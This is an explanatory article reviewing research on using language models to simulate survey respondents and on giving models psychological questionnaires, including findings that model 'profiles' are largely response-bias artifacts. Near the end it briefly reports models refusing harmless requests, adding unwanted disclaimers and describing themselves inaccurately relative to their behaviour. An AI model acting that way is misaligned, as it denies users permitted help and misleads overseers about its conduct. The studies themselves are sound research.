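The first hypothesis held on average. With personas, the models came closer to the real distribution on high-variation questions, however the researchers chose the personal details. Without personas, they did better on low-variation questions. The pattern appeared in both model families but was weaker in the German surveys. In the German General Social Survey, some results were reversed. The Qwen models did better on low-variation questions with three of the six ways of choosing details, and the Llama models without personas did better on high-variation questions. The German part of the World Values Survey followed the general pattern,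 so the exceptions seem specific to one survey rather than to Germany.

The team's second hypothesis was that personas would work best when an LLM chose which details to include, since a model might be able to identify the information it could use. Each persona in this study had five details, selected separately for each question. Two of the six selection methods used an LLM, which either picked five survey variables from a list or scored each variable for importance. The other four used statistics or the similarity of the questions' wording.

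This hypothesis failed. Choosing the five variables most strongly correlated with the answers to the target question worked best, and the random-forest ranking also beat both LLM methods. The LLMs' choices were also unstable. When the team repeated the selection, the smallest models put the same variable first in only about 15% of runs, and the largest Llama model did so in a little under 60%.

The comparison favored the correlation method, though, because it used real people's answers to the same question that the models then had to predict, while the LLMs saw only the wording of the questions. The failure shows that a researcher with suitable survey data should use it to build personas, but not that LLMs are poor judges of relevance when they have the same information.

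The first result may also have little to do with understanding people, because the test compares only overall distributions. On a question with a 50/50 split, a model could get a perfect score by answering at random, or even by giving every person the wrong answer. Varied personas make a model's answers more varied, which brings them closer to an even split and further from a lopsided one, whether or not the details are relevant. One of the six methods used the same five high-variation variables for every question, and the pattern appeared there too. Relevance must still matter somewhat, because the correlated details did better, particularly on divided questions. Personas with randomly chosen details would help to separate the two effects, but Fröhling and colleagues list this test among those they did not run.

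### Can simulated people replace respondents?

The main argument for simulating survey respondents is cost. Rupprecht's team cites a project that paid 1,052 people up to $100 each for hour-long interviews and used the transcripts to predict their survey answers, with impressive results. Personas made from public survey data cost almost nothing by comparison. They can be reused with better models, and researchers could test a questionnaire on them before paying for interviews. Simulation has also had some successes, such as a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3 closely reproduced the voting patterns of most American demographic groups.

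The failures are at least as well documented. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues concluded that LLMs could not replace the respondents of a major American election survey. The same year, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that models' answers depended heavily on the order and labelling of the options. After correcting for this, they found that the answers were spread almost evenly across the options. Others have found that models flatten or caricature demographic groups, a serious fault in a tool meant to represent people who are hard to survey.

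Newer models have not removed these problems. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 detailed personas of people in a Dutch panel, including information from their earlier survey answers. The models then predicted the same people's later answers. On the panel's recurring questions, the best personas brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the real one, but they raised the share of individual answers predicted exactly only from 48% to 54%. When the researchers sorted the real and the simulated respondents into groups with similar answers, the two groupings barely overlapped.

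Jia and colleagues also found that personas were most accurate on questions where answers varied little, which seems to contradict the findings of Fröhling's team. The results may differ partly because the teams measured different things. If 90% of people give the same answer, a model can be right 90% of the time by always predicting that answer, so individual accuracy is naturally highest where people agree. Questions that divide people remain hard for researchers who need to know who holds which opinion.

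Fröhling's team cautions against replacing human participants entirely. They suggest that researchers might instead ask some survey questions only to selected groups and use a model to estimate everyone else's answers. Even this would depend on real respondents, because the best method the team found for building personas used answers people had already given.

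## What did the study of language models' psychological profiles show, and does it hold up?

Wagner's survey and fact-checking studies used language models as research tools, but *AI Psychometrics* (2024) studied the models themselves by giving them psychological questionnaires written for people. Wagner was the third of five authors, after Max Pellert of the University of Mannheim and the GESIS psychologist Clemens Lechner, and before Beatrice Rammstedt and Markus Strohmaier. Later research supports the idea that questionnaires can distinguish between models, but it casts serious doubt on whether the scores measure anything like personality.

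A psychometric inventory is a standardised questionnaire whose answers researchers combine into scores for traits, values or attitudes. AI psychometrics uses psychological measurement methods to describe and compare AI models. The idea is older than language models. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric puzzles from an intelligence test, and in 2003 Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed "psychometric AI", which meant building machines that do well on every established test of mental ability. Pellert's team turned from ability to personality, values and beliefs, where questions have no right answers.

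Wagner and her colleagues assume that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing inevitably picks up traces of the writers' personalities, values and biases. They call the result psychological traits only "metaphorically speaking", and warn readers not to treat "mere prediction machines" as people. A trait in this sense is a regularity in a model's output. Such regularities could still matter, because companies use models to sort job applications and detect toxic posts.

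### From a questionnaire item to a score

The team considered getting answers from a model by having it fill in a hidden word or continue a text, but chose zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the categories in question.

The researchers used models that could estimate entailment, or whether one text follows from another. For example, "A man is playing the guitar" entails that someone is making music, but not that he is on a stage. They gave each model a questionnaire item with the possible responses, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", and the model returned a probability of entailment for each response. They then combined the answers into scales using each questionnaire's standard scoring rules.

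Suppose that a model receives the item "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable" and assigns the five responses, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. These numbers are invented, and weighting the responses by their probabilities is just one simple way to turn them into a score:

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 3 + 0.40 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 5 = 3.7$$

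The extraversion scale also has reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. If the model's average answer to "is reserved" is 3.4, a scorer flips it around the midpoint of the scale to get 2.6. The mean of 3.7 and 2.6 is 3.15, so the model's score on these two items is almost neutral.

Pellert and colleagues tested six models in English and three in German, mostly relatives of BERT, which Wagner's collaborators had used to detect sexism. They left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT because generative models can answer the same question differently each time, and the order of the examples in a prompt can change their answers. The team also could not run these models on its own computers, and OpenAI might alter or filter their output without notice, so nobody could be sure which version a study had examined. Other researchers can repeat the analysis of open models exactly and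 for free.

The choice made the study easier to check but less relevant to the chatbots most people use. The architectures it tested date from about 2019 to 2021, and none of the models was trained, as modern assistants are, to be helpful and harmless in conversation.

### What the five inventories showed

The first inventory has 44 items and measures the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The six English-language profiles were surprisingly alike, with high agreeableness and extraversion and low neuroticism. The German profiles differed more. One multilingual model, a version of DeBERTa, scored higher on agreeableness, openness and extraversion in English than in German. Pellert and colleagues suggest that the translation of the items or differences in the training text could explain such gaps.

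The team also tested the models with a 28-item questionnaire on the "dark tetrad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most models scored between 2 and 3 on the five-point scales, within the normal human range. The exceptions were DistilRoBERTa and BART, which scored high on narcissism.

To measure values, the researchers used 57 short portraits, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her". Respondents rate how similar the person described is to them on a scale from 1 to 6. Most models scored low on most of the ten values. DistilRoBERTa stood out for hedonism and stimulation, and DeBERTa for achievement. The questionnaire has versions with male and female pronouns, so the team could check whether a model's answers changed with the gender of the person portrayed.

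The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight people give to five kinds of moral concern. The models scored higher than politically moderate Americans on respect for authority, loyalty to one's group, and purity. American conservatives tend to stress these three concerns more than liberals do. The team presented the result as an initial observation for others to confirm or refute.

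The last inventory measures beliefs about gender and sex. All the models' answers leaned towards the view that people of the same gender are alike, and they tended to reject statements such as "Nonbinary gender identities are valid". Pellert and colleagues took this as a sign that the models might not deal adequately with people outside the traditional categories.

### The gender result in the press release

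The paper reports some indications of gender bias in some models when it compares their scores on the male and female versions of the values questionnaire, but it describes the differences as mostly small. The largest was in DeBERTa, which gave achievement a noticeably higher score when the portraits were of men.

*Study Shows that Language-Based AI Models Have Hidden Morals and Values* (2024), the University of Mannheim's press release about the paper, used this as its main example. It opens with AI applications that assume senior physicians are men and nurses are women. It reports that models emphasise achievement for men, while "security" and "tradition" dominate for women, but doesn't mention that most of the differences were small. It also leaves out the results on moral foundations and nonbinary identities, where the models showed more consistent tendencies.

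The release also describes the method with more certainty than the paper does. In it, Pellert says the study shows that psychometric tests used successfully on people for decades "can be transferred to AI models", while the paper concludes that several of its assumptions are untested.

Pellert and Lechner are the only researchers quoted. Wagner is mentioned only as joint head of her GESIS department, and the warning that monitoring could come too late in five or ten years is Pellert's. She shares credit for the proposal and the demonstrations with four co-authors, and her position in the author list indicates neither the lead nor the senior role. The subject fits her earlier work, since her 2021 article in *Nature* argued that researchers should justify the assumptions that connect their data to a concept.

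### Traits or habits of answering?

The study's main assumption is that a questionnaire written for people measures something comparable in a model. Pellert and colleagues called for more research on this point. As a warning, they cited tests in which models seemed to understand other people's beliefs until researchers made trivial changes to the stories. In their own study, nobody had told the models how the response options were ordered, yet the models did not rate strong agreement and strong disagreement as equally likely. This is encouraging, but it rules out only gross inconsistency.

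Other researchers soon raised similar doubts about the whole field. In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) set out seven requirements for testing language models and applied them to 25 recent studies. They found that the field lacked suitable methods for assessing reliability and construct validity. No one knew how much the results were due to test questions already in the models' training data.

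The most direct challenge came in June 2026, when Meyer, Garcia and Wulff asked in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* whether models differ in their traits or just in how they use a response scale. Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content, and others tend to disagree. Reverse-keyed items can reveal this response bias. An extravert should agree that she is outgoing and disagree that she is reserved, while someone biased toward agreeing will agree with both statements.

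Meyer and colleagues describe the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* the trait, *b* the response bias and *ε* random error. The sign *k* is +1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way. If the average raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are *R*<sub>f</sub> and *R*<sub>r</sub>, the two components are

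$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f - R_r), \qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f + R_r) - m.$$

The invented model above had averages of 3.7 and 3.4 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait estimate is 3.15 and its bias is 0.55, so it is barely extraverted but quite inclined to agree. If it answered the same way, a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would make it look extraverted, with a score of 3.7, and one with only reverse-keyed items would make it look introverted, with a score of 2.6.

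The team gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models, 46 open and ten proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Respondents' average scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items should correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in their traits, and positively if they differ mainly in response bias.

| Trait | Correlation among people | Correlation among models |
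|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

The share of the variation due to bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the correlation. For neuroticism, this share was 84% among models and 9% among people. Across the five traits, it ranged from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations stayed positive without those models.

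These shares describe differences between models, so they would barely reflect a trait that all models had to the same degree. If developers had trained every model to be equally agreeable, bias would account for most of the variation in agreeableness scores even though the trait was real. The data give little support for such shared traits, because the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale on all five traits.

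Meyer and colleagues then added 24 self-report scales and behavioural tasks on risk-taking. Researchers often judge a scale by whether its items produce consistent answers. Among the models, this consistency depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items, falling as that share rose (*r* = −0.95, against −0.41 among people). Scales made up of forward-keyed items looked highly reliable, but the reliability disappeared when the keying was balanced. A high reliability figure for a language model may therefore reflect only a tendency to give similar answers regardless of what the items say.

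Larger models were hardly less biased than smaller ones. The proprietary models did better and matched the typical person's level of bias on two of the five traits, though ten models are too few for firm conclusions. The study covered only personality and risk, and it tested each model in its default state, without a persona.

### What this means for the 2024 profiles

Meyer's team did not test BERT-style models or entailment scores, so their percentages do not apply directly to the earlier study. The entailment method also avoids one known source of bias, some chatbots' preference for whichever option is labelled "A". But a model can still favour responses that express agreement or disagreement, regardless of the item.

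The values results look vulnerable to this problem. All the portraits in that questionnaire are worded so that "very much like me" means the value is important. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's underlying theory treats some values as opposites, such as seeking power and caring for everyone's welfare. A respondent who rates nearly everything low has revealed few priorities, and a general tendency to choose low ratings would explain the pattern more simply.

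A similar doubt applies to the apparent conservatism. Moderate Americans give less weight to loyalty, authority and purity than to fairness and the avoidance of harm, so a model that rated every item about equally could score higher than them on the first three without any political leaning. The results on gender beliefs are somewhat less open to this doubt, because the scale for affirming diversity includes some items where agreement raises the score and others where it lowers it. The comparison of male and female pronouns is also safer, since a constant response bias would affect both versions equally.

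### Repeatable profiles in newer models

A profile could still help identify or monitor a model, even if it does not measure a trait. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues tested how repeatable such profiles are. They gave seven inventories, with 157 items in total, to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three Chinese developers. Each model completed the set five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item sent as a separate request.

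The profiles were distinctive enough that a classifier trained on the models' other runs could identify which model had produced a new run in 81% to 83% of cases, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy was up to 78% when the classifier was trained on answers in one language and tested on answers in the other. By contrast, Bodroža and colleagues, cited in *ActTraitBench* (2026), had earlier found that leading models often gave unstable answers when retested.

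Shao's team also analysed the items that a model failed to answer after five attempts, because it refused, called the item inapplicable or gave an unusable reply. These made up 13% of the total, ranging from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models often failed to answer items about extraversion or emotional stability, but rarely those about dominance or cruelty. The pattern of unanswered items alone was enough to identify the model in 67% to 78% of cases. The 2024 method could not detect such patterns, because an entailment model always returns probabilities.

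These results are consistent with those of Meyer and colleagues, who found that a model's response bias is itself stable. A classifier could therefore recognise a model by its bias as easily as by a trait. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have measured human-like personality, and they call the construct validity of the inventories provisional. Some scores also changed when the researchers reworded the instructions, most of all on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but they tested the new wording two months later, and the models may have changed in the meantime.

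On that questionnaire, the newer models generally gave more weight to fairness and harm than to authority, loyalty and purity, so the conservative emphasis found in 2024 is no guide to current assistants. The models' values have shifted too, and Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the field in *Large language model psychometrics*, found that models tend to favour benevolence, universalism, conformity and security over power and achievement.

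The Big Five results have changed less. The review reports high agreeableness and low neuroticism in modern models, much as Pellert's team found in older ones. Ye and colleagues attribute this profile to training that rewards safe and helpful answers, but the older models in the 2024 study had no such training. The wording of the items or the patterns of typical human text might explain the similarity, but neither study tests these explanations.

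### Do the profiles predict behaviour?

Pellert and colleagues acknowledged that their study did not establish a link between the profiles and behaviour. They showed how models respond to questionnaires, but not whether a model with a high narcissism score would, for example, treat job applicants differently from one with a low score. Such a link would make the profiles useful for preventing harm.

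The evidence since then is mostly discouraging. Ye and colleagues report that the values models choose on questionnaires often differ from those they express in conversation. However, Serapio-García and colleagues found that when a prompt gives a model a particular personality, its questionnaire scores can predict how it performs on a later task. In other work covered by the review, researchers predicted models' safety scores from the values in their free-form answers. Neither result shows that a default questionnaire profile, like those of 2024, predicts what a model will do.

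Weak tests of behaviour could also produce an apparent gap. The 2025 paper *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* points out that many such tests use tasks whose link to the trait nobody has independently checked, or tasks that closely resemble another questionnaire.

The problem may be that the questions ask models about parties and friendships. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this possibility with 300 items about things language models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered the items 30 times, and the answers formed five consistent scales. Contreras then had 151 people and a group of language models rate 2,500 samples of the 25 models' open-ended writing.

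The models' descriptions of themselves barely correlated with the human ratings (0.09 on average), though verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions agreed much better with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with those by people (0.18). A researcher who checked a model's self-description only against another model's ratings could therefore mistake their agreement for evidence of how the model behaves towards people.
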